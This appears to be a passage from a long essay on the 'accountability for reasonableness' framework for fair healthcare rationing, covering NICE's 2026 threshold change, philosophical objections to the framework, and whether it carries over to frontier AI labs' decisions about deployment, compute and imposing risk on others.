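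Parliament had little influence on the change. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that the regulations took effect on 24 March. A week earlier, a House of Lords committee had complained that the government had not explained the policy well enough for it to be clearly understood. In April the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which judges legal quality rather than policy, criticised the regulations for an unusual or unexpected use of ministers' legal powers. According to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, the committee made this complaint about only 4 of the 1,324 instruments it examined that session. Members of both Houses tabled motions against the regulations, but these lapsed when the session ended.

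An MP or peer asked how the public and Parliament would scrutinise changes to the threshold. Ahmed (2026), a health minister, replied briefly in *Medical Treatments* that the government had engaged with NICE, NHS England, the drug industry and "other parties", and that the Health Secretary had written to two committee chairs.

The deal also affected appraisals already under way. If a committee turned down a drug that might be approved under the new range, NICE (2025) planned to withhold the refusal, wait for the new power, and then raise the threshold by £5,000 "automatically", with no further committee discussion. Patients would not have to wait for a second appraisal, but a refusal could become an approval without the committee considering what had changed.

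Ministers raised the price limit for all new drugs partly to win relief from tariffs and so support the economy. A patient could accept this as a relevant reason, since the NHS depends on a healthy economy. But NICE does not let its committees count the economic benefit when a drug gets patients back to work. Someone whose treatment was refused under that rule could fairly ask why ministers could consider the economy when they raised the limit.

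### Who loses when NICE says yes

The patients who gain from the higher threshold are easy to identify. Writing as Health Secretary to Parliament's health committee in July, Murray (2026) listed nine medicines that NICE would have been unlikely to recommend under the old threshold, including treatments for a brain tumour and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. NICE had expected three to five extra medicines a year, but the release of paused appraisals may have inflated the early count. The industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026).

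Economists estimate what other patients lose by working out how much health the same money would buy elsewhere in the NHS. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* cites work at the University of York that puts the cost of a QALY from existing NHS care at £5,000 to £15,000, well below either version of the threshold. At £15,000 per QALY, the extra £60,000 spent on each patient in the lung drug example would have produced 4 QALYs for other people. Even if the company cut its price until the drug just met the new £35,000 limit, other patients would lose 3.5 QALYs for every 1.5 that treated patients gained.

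In a *Lancet* study, *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, Naci and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to drugs recommended between 2000 and 2020. They estimated that the drugs gave patients 3.75 million additional QALYs at an additional cost of £75.1 billion. Spending that money on existing services, at £15,000 per QALY, would have produced about 5 million QALYs. On these figures, NICE's recommendations caused a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs across the population.

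That result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so if existing care also cost £20,000 per QALY, the gains and losses would cancel out. At £30,000, the population would have gained 1.25 million QALYs instead of losing them. The study also counts every QALY equally, whereas NICE deliberately accepts some loss to help the severely ill. Still, the York range is the best available guide to what other patients give up, and all of it lies below the threshold ministers have just raised.

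Estimates of the trade deal's effects are more contested. Murray put its cost in England at about £1 billion over the current spending period, with larger costs to follow. Karl Claxton, a York economist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that raising the upper limit alone would eventually cost about £5 billion. The Morning Star's *Campaigners call on Burnham to 'red card' pharma deal with US* (2026) reported that an analysis in the *BMJ* projected £45 billion diverted from patient care and 229,000 excess deaths.

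Murray rejected such figures because spending on new medicines would have grown even without the deal. This is a fair objection to any estimate that attributes all of the growth to the deal. He also said that the estimates of deaths ignored the drugs' benefits and wrongly assumed that the money would come from cuts to frontline services. The objection about cuts is weaker because, as the health economist Ed Wilson told The Pharmaceutical Journal, new money also has alternative uses, and shorter waiting lists would probably produce more health than new drugs.

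The government could have narrowed the dispute by publishing its own modelling. Murray declined to share it in full even in confidence, because long-range forecasts are unreliable and disclosure could weaken Britain's position in negotiations, including the yearly review with the United States. NICE makes a similar argument for keeping drug discounts secret, but a secret discount conceals one figure in one appraisal. Without the modelling, the public cannot see how much the government expects other patients to lose under the whole policy.

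The Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement* (2026) and a *BMJ* article, *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* (2026), call for more disclosure about the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal. In September, six parliamentary committee chairs asked the National Audit Office to examine the deal's value for money (Bone, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*, 2026). Campaigners have turned to the courts, according to Dearden's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026).

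### Did the conditions make refusals easier to accept?

NICE's history is only weak evidence on whether people accept a refusal more readily when the four conditions hold. NICE had endorsed A4R by 2008, but its refusals of cancer drugs that year still caused enough anger to change the rules. Unexplained refusals might have caused more anger, but nobody can tell without a comparison.

REACT, a research project in Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia, tried to apply the conditions in one health district in each country. In each district, local health managers and researchers described how the district set priorities, compared this with the four conditions and tried to close the gaps. Byskov and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems within limited resources*. Health workers and community representatives in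 all three districts found that the values behind A4R matched their own. The effects ranged from greater awareness of fairness to involving more staff and outside groups in decisions.

These modest but real gains suggest that the standard can be used far beyond rich countries. However, they are changes in how managers worked, and do not show that residents' health improved or that people who missed out were more willing to accept it. Because the team studied only one district per country, it also could not easily separate the effect of the conditions from other changes at the time.

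Researchers in Ontario mostly used A4R as a checklist. They studied how a hospital set its priorities, interviewed the people involved and noted where practice fell short of the conditions. *Priority setting in hospitals* (Gibson, Martin and Singer, 2005) found that differences in power among the participants affected whose reasons carried weight. A hospital can publish relevant reasons even if it chose them in a meeting where junior staff were afraid to disagree with senior doctors. The paper proposed a fifth condition, empowerment, which would require an organisation to reduce such differences, but it did not test whether adding this condition leads to better decisions.

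*Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (Kieslich and Littlejohns, 2015) is a protocol for a study of England's clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that then bought most NHS care. The study was to use an audit tool, based partly on the four conditions, to check whether the groups' procedures matched the standard. But a group could pass the audit while its patients resented every refusal. Testing whether A4R raises acceptance would require comparing patients who received the same refusal with and without published reasons and a real chance to appeal. None of the studies in Africa, Ontario or England made that comparison.

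## Can a fair procedure make a decision legitimate without agreed principles?

Without such a comparison, the case for A4R still rests mainly on theory, as Daniels accepts in *Accountability for Reasonableness and Priority Setting in Health* (2016). Philosophers have raised several objections to the theory, most of which apply to a simple case where two committees follow the procedure perfectly but disagree.

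### Two committees and one drug

Suppose two neighbouring regions, North and South, each have a committee with £6 million left to spend. Either committee could buy a drug for 100 people with a fatal muscle disease, at £60,000 each, or a physiotherapy programme for 3,000 people with painful knees, at £2,000 each. The evidence is the same in both regions. The drug gives each patient 2 QALYs and the programme gives each patient 0.1:

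Drug: 100 × 2 = 200 QALYs

Physiotherapy: 3,000 × 0.1 = 300 QALYs

Both committees believe a QALY should count for more when it goes to someone who is dying. The drug is the better choice if those QALYs are weighted at more than 1.5 (300 ÷ 200). North's committee settles on a weight of 2 and buys the drug, while South's settles on 1.2 and refuses it. Both publish their reasoning, hear appeals and answer to the same regulator.

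Daniels recalls that when the World Health Organization was discussing how to introduce HIV drugs, some people wanted to start in city hospitals, where more patients would get treatment. Others wanted to place some clinics where they would serve rural patients, even if fewer people were treated overall. Each side had a reason that the other could recognise as relevant.

### Reasons without weights

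A patient in South might argue that the procedure gave her no reason to accept the refusal. It let the committee consider both her short life expectancy and the 3,000 people in pain, but it left the weight of each to the members' inclinations, and other members might have been inclined differently. The bioethicist Annette Rid made a similar complaint about the relevance condition. In *Just health*, a set of replies to critics of his book of the same name, Daniels summarises her as worrying that the condition is unclear and "does little work".

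Daniels replies that he never expected deliberation to end in consensus, and that some disputes will need a vote, by a simple majority or a larger one. So he would regard the split between North and South as the kind of reasonable disagreement the standard allows.

I think this reply succeeds if the question is only whether South's committee had the right to decide. People accept many authorities that choose within a range of permissible answers, and two juries can hear the same evidence and disagree without either abusing its power. The condition would also stop South from refusing the drug because most of the patients were poor or because the chairman owned a chain of physiotherapy clinics.

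North's patients could also hold their committee to the weight of 2 as a precedent. Charlton and DiStefano use this kind of consistency as a separate test. They coded 20 NICE policy documents, found 7 values, 63 principles and 176 more specific standards, and checked whether these were consistent with one another. Much of the policy was, but they found conflicts over cost-effectiveness, priority for particular groups, uncertainty and innovation. Consistency is a demanding test, since NICE had not met it after two decades of practice. It is also an incomplete test, because North and South could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree indefinitely.

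The disagreement also creates a problem for a patient who lives just south of the border. *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* (Norheim, 2016) lists area of residence, alongside race and gender, among the unacceptable grounds for treating people differently. Neither committee discriminated by address, but their decisions together mean that patients are treated differently only because of where they live. A national committee could remove the difference by choosing one weight for both regions, but A4R would not determine which weight to choose.

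Multi-criteria decision analysis could settle the weight in advance. It lists the relevant criteria, gives each a weight and ranks the options by their total score. If a survey of residents produced a weight of 1.6, both committees would buy the drug. Daniels is sceptical, much as he was of Nord's surveys, because he thinks the criteria should come out of deliberation and the right weight may vary with the context. He does think the method can help a committee organise its discussion. It would at least have shown North and South that they disagreed about only one number.

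Badano would tighten the relevance condition instead. He proposes a "full acceptability condition", under which decision-makers must look for a rationale that every reasonable person can accept, not just accept as relevant. Any decision about scarce resources has losers, so he follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel and looks for the decision that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. The committee would compare people in pairs. A dying patient stands to lose 2 QALYs and a knee patient 0.1, so the dying patient has the stronger complaint, and South's decision fails the condition.

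The argument for this comes from Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism. One person may sensibly accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, but no single person receives the 300 QALYs from the physiotherapy programme, which are spread over 3,000 people who each gain little. Badano argues that asking a dying patient to give way to that total sacrifices her to a group in which no individual has a claim as strong as hers.

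His condition would narrow the list of reasons. In *Deliberative Democracy, Public Reason and the Allocation of Clinical Care Resources*, Badano (2014) concluded that only four of the commonly proposed values survive a strict test of this kind: priority to the worst-off, ability to benefit, the special importance of clinical care, and cost. His later article suggests that extra credit for innovative drugs would probably fail because no individual's claim is based on it.

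The stricter test still requires judgement. If the committee compared only pairs of people, it would favour the dying patient over 3,000 knee patients, or 3 million. Badano recognises that this is hard to accept in some cases, and discusses the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's proposal to consider how many people have weaker claims when those claims are strong enough to be relevant to the stronger one. The committees would then have to decide whether a painful knee is relevant to a death, and North and South could disagree about that too. Badano leaves a full evaluation of his condition for later work. The condition also assumes that reasonable people should reject most adding up of benefits, one of the questions Daniels thought reasonable people could not settle.

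If the objection succeeds, A4R only filters out unacceptable reasons. A patient in South could use it to confirm that the committee did not refuse her for a corrupt or discriminatory reason, but not that 1.2 was a better weight than 2.

### Reasons that the test keeps out

The relevance condition also depends on a judgement about who is fair-minded. A man in South might believe, on religious grounds, that nobody may trade a dying person's life for other people's comfort. A decision that binds him should rest on a process he can recognise as fair. Yet this process excludes his most important reason because his neighbours do not share his faith. It does so for the sake of justifying oneself to others on shared terms, a value he may not rank as highly as they do. *The ethical canary* (2024), an article on moral justification in priority-setting, notes that critics have challenged A4R's disregard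 for faith-based reasons. Nunes and Rego (2013), in *Priority Setting in Health Care*, suggest that a process that included more of society's moral and religious traditions might be fairer.

The best reply is to reverse the case. If South's committee had refused to fund contraception because most of its members thought it sinful, a resident who did not share their religion would have a serious complaint. The believer can hardly expect a protection he would deny her. He also loses less than it seems, because he can argue without mentioning God that dying patients have a special claim, and North's committee accepted that argument.

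Some critics would rather allow reasons of every kind and judge them on merits such as consistency and plausibility. One advantage is that committee members could give their actual reasons. If a member votes for the drug out of faith but has to give a secular reason, the published rationale leaves out her actual one, and the public learns less about how the committee decided. But a health committee is badly placed to judge whether a religious doctrine is plausible. A sensible compromise is to allow any reason in the discussion and apply the relevance condition only to the reasons on which the committee bases its decision. Daniels's wording allows this, since the condition is about the rationale for a decision.

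The charge that the standard contains substantive values is harder to answer. Badano points out that the conflicts Daniels uses to justify A4R are all between cost-effectiveness and some other concern, such as fair chances or priority for the sickest, and never between two of those other concerns. Badano takes this, along with the phrase "value for money" in Daniels's later wording of the relevance condition, as signs that cost-effectiveness has a privileged place in the theory. A committee would give it that place if it started with the physiotherapy programme's 300 QALYs and then asked whether anything justified a departure. It would not if it started with the dying patients, but it could satisfy the relevance condition either way.

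Daniels can answer that cost-effectiveness is only one input to the decision, and that it has moral appeal because spending money efficiently meets more people's needs. Norheim says that very few ethicists would call cost-effectiveness irrelevant. But these points defend cost-effectiveness as a value and do not show that the procedure is neutral. Daniels and Sabin did not really claim neutrality, since their 2008 update in the *BMJ* says that general considerations of justice constrain every decision.

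So the objection succeeds against anyone who presents A4R as free of moral assumptions. A4R can still serve as a standard for people who already accept that they owe each other reasons they can share. Someone who rejects that idea may still get a hearing and a predictable decision from the procedure, but the reasons it gives were not designed to persuade them.

### A share in the decision

Another objection is that explaining a decision to people is different from letting them take part in it. It has two premises and a conclusion:

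1. A decision that binds people is legitimate only if they had some share in making it, either directly or through representatives.
2. An organisation can meet all four conditions by deciding in private, publishing its reasons afterwards and hearing appeals.
3. Therefore, an organisation can meet all four conditions and still make an illegitimate decision.

The second premise is true of the conditions as Daniels and Sabin wrote them. Under those conditions, South's patients might not learn that the committee was considering their drug until they read the refusal.

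Ontario's strategy for reducing waiting times, launched in 2004, shows that publicity can be one-sided. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* (Bruni, Laupacis and colleagues, 2007) drew on 25 documents and interviews with 28 people, including officials, clinicians and patient advocates. The province appointed expert panels of doctors, managers and researchers, with no lay members. It published their reports on a website within ten working days of receiving them, but did not ask for comments there. The strategy covered five areas of care chosen by the federal government, and one interviewee thought that the five "came off the top of somebody's head". Ontario also did not fully meet the other conditions, since it had no formal appeals process and did not explain how or why it reached its decisions. The case therefore cannot show what participation alone would have added.

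Defenders of A4R can question how direct a share in the decision the first premise requires. Badano (2018), in *Substance in procedures for healthcare resource allocation*, argues that philosophers developed these procedures mainly for unelected administrators, who make most rationing decisions. Elected politicians answer the general questions, such as whether everybody should have access to health care. On this view, South's residents have a share in the decision because they elect the government that created the committee and set its budget. The four conditions then regulate the discretion the government has left to the committee.

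This reply is good for a public committee but weak for a private insurer. Badano includes private administrators in the theory's scope, yet nobody elected the insurer's board, and the insurer's members may have joined because their employer chose the plan. Daniels would add that published reasons teach people how and why a health system sets limits. He regards this "social learning" as a requirement of justice in its own right, because people affected by a decision must understand its rationale. But a patient can understand a decision without having had any part in it.

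More participation would also create problems. If South put the choice to a vote of the patients affected, the knee patients would outnumber the dying by 30 to 1. Daniels and Sabin were already wary of relying on votes alone. Interviewees in Ontario also worried that members of the public would have personal biases, too little time or interest, and trouble with the technical material. These problems are reasons to design participation carefully, for instance by consulting both groups on a draft, as NICE does, but they don't justify leaving people out.

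Daniels and Sabin can accept such additions, because they say the form of the procedure should depend on the institution. But the original four conditions do not require them. If the objection succeeds, A4R describes how an organisation should use authority it already has. That authority has to come from elsewhere, such as an election, a law or the informed consent of the people who join.

### Power inside and outside the meeting

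Suppose a senior surgeon chairs South's committee and proposes a weight of 1.2. A nurse who looks after patients with the muscle disease thinks it should be 2, but she stays silent because she has to work with the surgeon. The committee publishes a relevant reason for its decision, and its minutes look the same as they would if every member had believed in 1.2.

Gibson, Martin and Singer proposed their empowerment condition to deal with this problem. To meet it, South could ask members to write down their preferred weight before the chair speaks, or pay for someone to help the small muscle disease charity with its submission. These measures cost little and don't require anyone to agree about the drug.

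Badano thinks the procedure is especially vulnerable to powerful interests because it leaves the weights to intuition. People often cannot explain why a weight of 1.2 feels right and 2 feels excessive, so nobody can tell whether they are reporting their intuitions honestly. A committee that wanted to please a drug company could choose a weight of 2 and call it a moral judgement.

His main example is Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. The National Health Service already used it for advanced disease when promising results for early-stage disease appeared in 2005. Newspapers accused officials of denying women a wonder drug, and a patient group took a petition to Downing Street. The local bodies that bought care had to decide whether to fund it for early-stage patients before NICE had assessed its value for money and before the European regulator had received the data it needed to judge the drug's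 safety for them. The Health Secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said she wanted the drug in widespread use. One local body had refused to bypass the licensing process, but it reversed its decision after she met its staff.

Daniels largely concedes the point about power. He writes that he and Sabin became much more aware of how little anyone knows about running deliberation well. For example, charismatic jurors can distort a jury's discussion, and nobody clearly knows which rules would prevent this. He also acknowledges that a deliberative process can conceal who really holds power. He and Sabin never claimed that their four conditions were sufficient, and he says they are open to adding another, given a good argument for it.

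The argument for empowerment seems good enough to me. Empowerment addresses an obvious weakness, and it suits a standard based on exchanging reasons. But it would have done little in the Herceptin case, where the pressure came from the press and a government minister. It is also not always obvious whom to empower. Badano observes that the interests of drug companies and patient groups generally converge, so a committee that helps a patient group be heard may also amplify a company that already has plenty of influence. In such cases, a committee needs protection from pressure as well as a wider range of voices.

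If no extra condition can remove the effects of power, published reasons are better evidence that a decision can be defended than of what caused it. Badano accepts that publishing reasons is still better than secrecy. He finds it hard to imagine a local official openly saying that he had funded Herceptin to escape pressure from the Health Secretary. Having to find a better reason makes some decisions impossible to defend.

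### Does procedure replace ethical argument?

Richard Ashcroft, one of the critics Badano cites, titled a 2008 article *Fair process and the redundancy of bioethics*. The worry is that if a fair process makes its result fair, nothing is left to argue about once the process ends. An ethicist could check that South's committee had published its minutes and heard the appeal, but could not say that it had wronged the people with muscle disease. It seems strange to give up that judgment, because the patients' complaint is that they had a stronger claim than people with sore knees, and they may well be right.

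Whether Daniels is committed to this view depends on what kind of procedural justice A4R is meant to be. A criminal trial is fair to the extent that it meets an outside standard, convicting all and only the guilty, while a coin toss has no standard of fairness outside itself. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, argues that A4R is not a clear case of any of the classic types and that Daniels is "remarkably unclear" about which criterion of fairness it meets. She thinks "constrained pure procedural justice" fits best, meaning that a fair process settles only what requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination, leave open. She concludes that A4R's conditions need further specification and amendment.

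Daniels replied that the applications in his book should already have made this view clear, so he and Rid seem to agree about what the theory is. Under it, philosophers can still argue about what the constraints exclude and look for a principle that would defeat the procedure's result. For example, a persuasive argument that dying patients should get a weight of at least 1.5 would be grounds for South to reopen its decision.

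I doubt that this fully answers the objection. The members of the two committees argue about what they owe to dying patients, whereas nobody argues about which side deserves to win a coin toss. Their arguments make sense only if one answer can be better than another before anybody votes. It would be odd for the losing members in South to conclude from being outvoted that they had been mistaken about fairness. They could more naturally say that the committee had the right to make the decision but made the wrong one.

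The claim that fair procedures produce fair results is also difficult to test. Daniels notes that researchers could measure legitimacy if they agreed on what it was, but A4R exists because people do not agree on what a fair allocation is. Without that agreement, researchers have no shared standard for judging whether the results are fair.

Norheim rejects the idea that a fair process should replace substantive criteria, and thinks ethicists agree on more than Daniels's list of unsolved problems suggests. He names three widely accepted criteria: cost-effectiveness, priority to the worse-off, and protection from ruinous medical bills. North and South accepted the first two and still disagreed, so these criteria limit what a procedure has to settle but do not remove the need for one. Neither committee could have ignored the severity of the muscle disease, and they disagreed only about how much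 weight to give it.

Another version of the objection is that legitimacy itself depends on a decision's substance. William Smith, to whom Badano replied in 2018, argues that theorists like Daniels contradict themselves by saying both that following the right process makes a law legitimate and that a vastly unjust law cannot be legitimate. Smith's example is the United States before the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance. If honest deliberation had no chance of ending a vast injustice, a failed attempt that followed all the rules would seem both legitimate and illegitimate.

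Badano answers that these theorists never meant procedure to be sufficient. They also rely on broader principles of justice, which the philosopher Leonard Fleck calls "constitutional principles," to rule out some proposals before deliberation begins. This removes the contradiction, but it means a committee cannot claim legitimacy from A4R if the system it serves is seriously unjust. If South had excluded its poorest residents from health care, publishing good reasons for its choice of drugs would not have made up for that.

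The same disagreement has reappeared in a debate about a 2023 World Bank report on fair ways to finance universal health coverage. According to *response to critics of open and inclusive fair processes*, one critic argues that fair procedure matters only when it helps produce a fair distribution, or when principles of fair distribution do not settle the details. The report's defenders reply that they meant their work on procedure to complement work on distribution. The difference hardly matters for North and South, because the widely accepted principles do not settle the weight, so even the critic would care how the committees chose it.

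If the objection succeeds, Daniels has to give up the claim that South's refusal was fair because the process was fair. He can keep the claim that South was entitled to refuse, provided the wider system is reasonably just. Patients and philosophers would then be free to say that South should have bought the drug.

### Agreeing on the procedure

All of this assumes people can agree on a fair procedure more easily than on a fair result. Daniels credits his former colleague Marc Roberts with pointing out this assumption, and says it is often true. But Nunes and Rego quote an earlier passage in which Daniels admitted that what counts as a fair procedure for these disputes "is itself a matter of controversy". *The ethical canary* adds that a procedure may lose legitimacy if people think it is unfair. Patients in South might want a lottery, for instance, which would give them some chance of getting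 the drug. A second procedure for choosing between a lottery and a committee would be open to the same dispute.

I think Daniels's assumption is plausible for some of the conditions. A dying patient and a knee patient both have reason to want published decisions and a chance to appeal, since either of them could lose next time. They have less reason to agree about relevance, the condition that deals most directly with moral disagreement, because a rule that excluded small benefits would favour the dying patient, while a rule that counted every benefit equally would favour the knee patient.

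A fair procedure can make a decision legitimate even when people disagree about how to rank the patients, but they still have to agree on some principles. They have to accept that they owe each other reasons, that some grounds for refusal are unacceptable, that those who lose deserve a hearing, and that the committee is the right body to decide.

Daniels does not go so far as to say that justice requires A4R. He believes that institutions must be able to sustain whatever justice requires, given what people are like. He has some reason for optimism because each of the four conditions is familiar, but he knows of no institution that has met all four for long enough to show that such an arrangement can last. He would still set up such institutions and modify them as problems appeared.

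## Are a lab's choices enough like healthcare rationing?

Nobody appears to have published work applying A4R to a frontier lab's decisions about deployment or compute. The closest precedent concerns simpler software, like the programs courts use to score defendants. Pak-Hang Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that the makers of such software face much the same problem as Daniels and Sabin's insurers.

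### Wong's argument about algorithms

Wong's manuscript, which he revised substantially before publication, discusses COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

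Both statements can be true at once. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in a second group. The tool labels 40 people in the first group high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 16 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 75 percent of the people labelled high risk reoffend, and the tool catches 60 percent of reoffenders. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (20 percent), and 4 of the 80 in the second (5 percent). The developer could equalise these false alarm rates and keep the label equally reliable only by missing many more of the first group's reoffenders.

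So the developer has to decide whose interests to favour, and better engineering will not remove that choice. Wong sees three parallels with health insurance: reasonable people disagree about the right answer, no answer satisfies every reasonable claim, and the decision often falls to a private organisation that answers directly only to its shareholders.

Wong makes the four conditions somewhat stricter. Under his version, a company must explain in plain language who stands to gain and lose from its algorithm, or its use of the algorithm is illegitimate. He favours Badano's full acceptability condition over the original relevance condition, and he wants public agencies to enforce the procedure. He admits that the framework is far from complete, especially on how the public would deliberate.

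Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, found that criteria can meet the relevance condition and still disadvantage some groups. American policy once allocated donated kidneys to gain the most quality-adjusted life years per organ. Most donors were white, and a close tissue match helps a transplant last, so people of colour received fewer kidneys although nobody had used race as a reason. Heinrichs therefore argues that decision-makers should measure how their criteria affect different groups as well as justify the criteria. A lab that tested its safeguards only in English could likewise give acceptable reasons for a release and still leave speakers of other languages less protected.

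Other writers have proposed similar standards for AI without using A4R. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) argues that those who use algorithms to make decisions owe the people affected a justification based on shared public reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) proposes looking for fair ways to choose an AI system's values instead of trying to identify the true moral theory.

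Wong's case supports using accountability for reasonableness outside medicine, particularly by private developers. But the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could count the errors they were arguing about. A frontier lab has to judge the chance of a harm that has never happened and could affect people who have never used its products.

### What carries over from insurers to labs

A lab's decisions about safety resources resemble healthcare rationing more closely than its deployment decisions do. Compute is limited in the way a health budget is, but releasing a model uses up nothing comparable. A4R can still apply to deployment, because it is useful wherever people have reasonable claims that can't all be satisfied. Wong's developers, for example, faced a mathematical limit rather than a shortage. A researcher who wants a powerful biology model now and a neighbour who wants no added danger from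 it also have such claims.

Like healthcare rationing, labs' choices involve disagreements about values. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists two unsettled questions: how to tie the limits of acceptable risk to actual harms, and how to trade off competing aims in deployment decisions when many effects are hard to quantify. Better forecasts would help with both but would leave moral questions open.

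The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives two examples. In the first, a planner must accept either a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies or a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so a planner who minimises expected deaths would choose the risk to the fifty. Someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters would choose the risk to the one person. In the second example, the planner can expose one person to a 90 percent chance of death or a hundred people to a 1 percent chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so a planner following the same rule would expose the one person to the 90 percent chance. Many people would think that unfair, for much the same reason that Alice wanted a lottery for the heart.

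Like the insurers, labs are also private companies that make decisions of public importance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, found that respondents considered the public most vulnerable to AI risks but gave developers and governments the main responsibility for most of those risks. According to the study, this division is normal for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. However, those industries have established ways for people to hold the responsible parties to account, which for AI are only emerging or do not exist.

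Labs also have to make decisions before people agree, but usually less urgently than insurers do. An insurer that postpones a decision on a drug in effect refuses it to patients who need it in the meantime. When a lab postpones a release, most people are left roughly where they were, although the model's benefits arrive later and the lab may fall behind competitors.

### Withholding a benefit and imposing a risk

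Suppose a lab has built a model that is very good at biology. The lab estimates that releasing it would speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives, but would also create a 1 in 100,000 chance of an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10 (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000), so the release would save an expected net 40 lives. An analyst who ranked options by expected health would recommend it.

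A person exposed to the outbreak could still object that the lab had created a new danger. The patient who was denied coverage for clopidogrel could not make this objection, because her insurer did not cause her heart disease. The contrast is not perfectly sharp, since refusing to cover the drug makes a heart attack more likely than covering it would, and 50 people would die if the lab withheld the model. But most people think that endangering others needs a better justification than declining to help them.

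Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. The Encyclopedia points out that any resident could then veto any driver in town, since every car slightly raises the chance that somebody will be killed. One solution it discusses, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, starts from a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. Society may override this right when the risk is part of a fair exchange that also benefits the person exposed. For instance, I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way.

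A decent public health system meets this test fairly easily. A patient who loses treatment because the NHS bought the lung drug belongs to the same system as the lung patients, and may gain next year. A lab's customers might also accept the exchange. It is much less clear that a farmer in a country where the lab offers no service should accept it, because he shares the danger of an outbreak but may wait decades for the new medicines, if they reach him at all.

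This difference makes the relevance condition harder to apply, because Daniels wrote it for members of a health plan. It can be adapted by requiring the lab to give reasons that everyone exposed could recognise as relevant, including people who will never be customers. If the lab argued that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, it would then also have to say what the farmer gets in return. It could offer cheap access to the resulting medicines or pay for disease surveillance in his country.

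William Saunders proposes a stricter test in *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay he published in 2024 after three years on OpenAI's safety teams. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a human can.) He thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and suggests that benefits ten times the harms might be enough. The biology model would fail this test, since it would have to save 100 lives to offset 10 expected deaths. Readers of the essay objected that such a margin would stop almost any honest lab from taking a serious risk. The relevance condition cannot settle the right margin, just as it could not settle the weight that North and South gave to dying patients.

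The enforcement condition also fits labs less well. Voluntary regulation makes some sense when members can leave a health plan that breaks its promises, but the farmer has no contract to cancel. Public enforcement, which Wong insists on, is therefore a necessary change for risks of this kind.

With either change, the lab would still lack his consent. Reasons he ought to accept may justify exposing him to a risk, but they don't show that he agreed to it.

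### Revenue, irreversible harm and weak evidence

NICE can tell a patient that the money it saves will pay for other people's care. A lab that cuts its safety testing might use the chips to serve paying customers or train a more profitable model, so it explains very little by saying "we needed the compute elsewhere." An insurer strains the relevance condition in the same way when it doesn't explain how it will use its savings. Like the insurer, the lab can address this by saying what it will use the compute for and why that matters to people outside the company. It might argue that revenue pays for later safety research, but the argument would be incomplete unless the lab said how much of the revenue would fund that research.

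Irreversible harm is a larger problem, because the appeals condition assumes that an organisation can correct its mistakes. Some mistakes in medicine are irreversible too. A patient who dies while waiting for an appeal gains nothing from winning it, but the health plan can still cover the drug for the next patient. After a severe enough outbreak, a lab may be able to correct much less, and it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

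Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores two versions of a principle for such cases. The first holds that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because it would destroy something irreplaceable. The loss of a species would be such a harm. The second covers harm that people could repair in principle but that would be too extensive for them to repair in practice. A flood that destroyed more homes than a country could rebuild might be an example.

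A principle like this would rule out some releases before any committee weighed benefits against harms. A4R can accommodate such a limit, just as it already excludes discriminatory decisions. For the others, people need a chance to object before the model is released.

Later revision would still be worthwhile, as the history of car airbags shows. Before manufacturers introduced airbags widely around 1990, engineers had crash-tested them with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused many injuries, mostly minor, and engineers learned to reduce them by studying real accidents. A lab can learn from small failures in the same way, but it shouldn't plan to learn from an outbreak it caused.

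Weak evidence affects both publicity and relevance. NICE normally has trial results, while the lab's figure of 1 in 100,000 would rest largely on judgement, because no record of past releases could supply a reliable rate. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths would rise to 100, and the release would be expected to cause 50 more deaths than it prevented. The break-even point is 1 in 20,000, and nobody knows how to measure the danger precisely enough to tell whether the risk is above or below that.

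The lab could still tell people what kind of evidence it has. Saunders ranks mathematical proof highest but considers it impossible for AI. A more realistic standard is a safety case, an argument that dangerous behaviour cannot happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support. An argument that no outsider has examined ranks much lower, and a general feeling among people who have used the model a little ranks last. A lab that published only "we judge the risk to be acceptable" would conceal which of these it was relying on.

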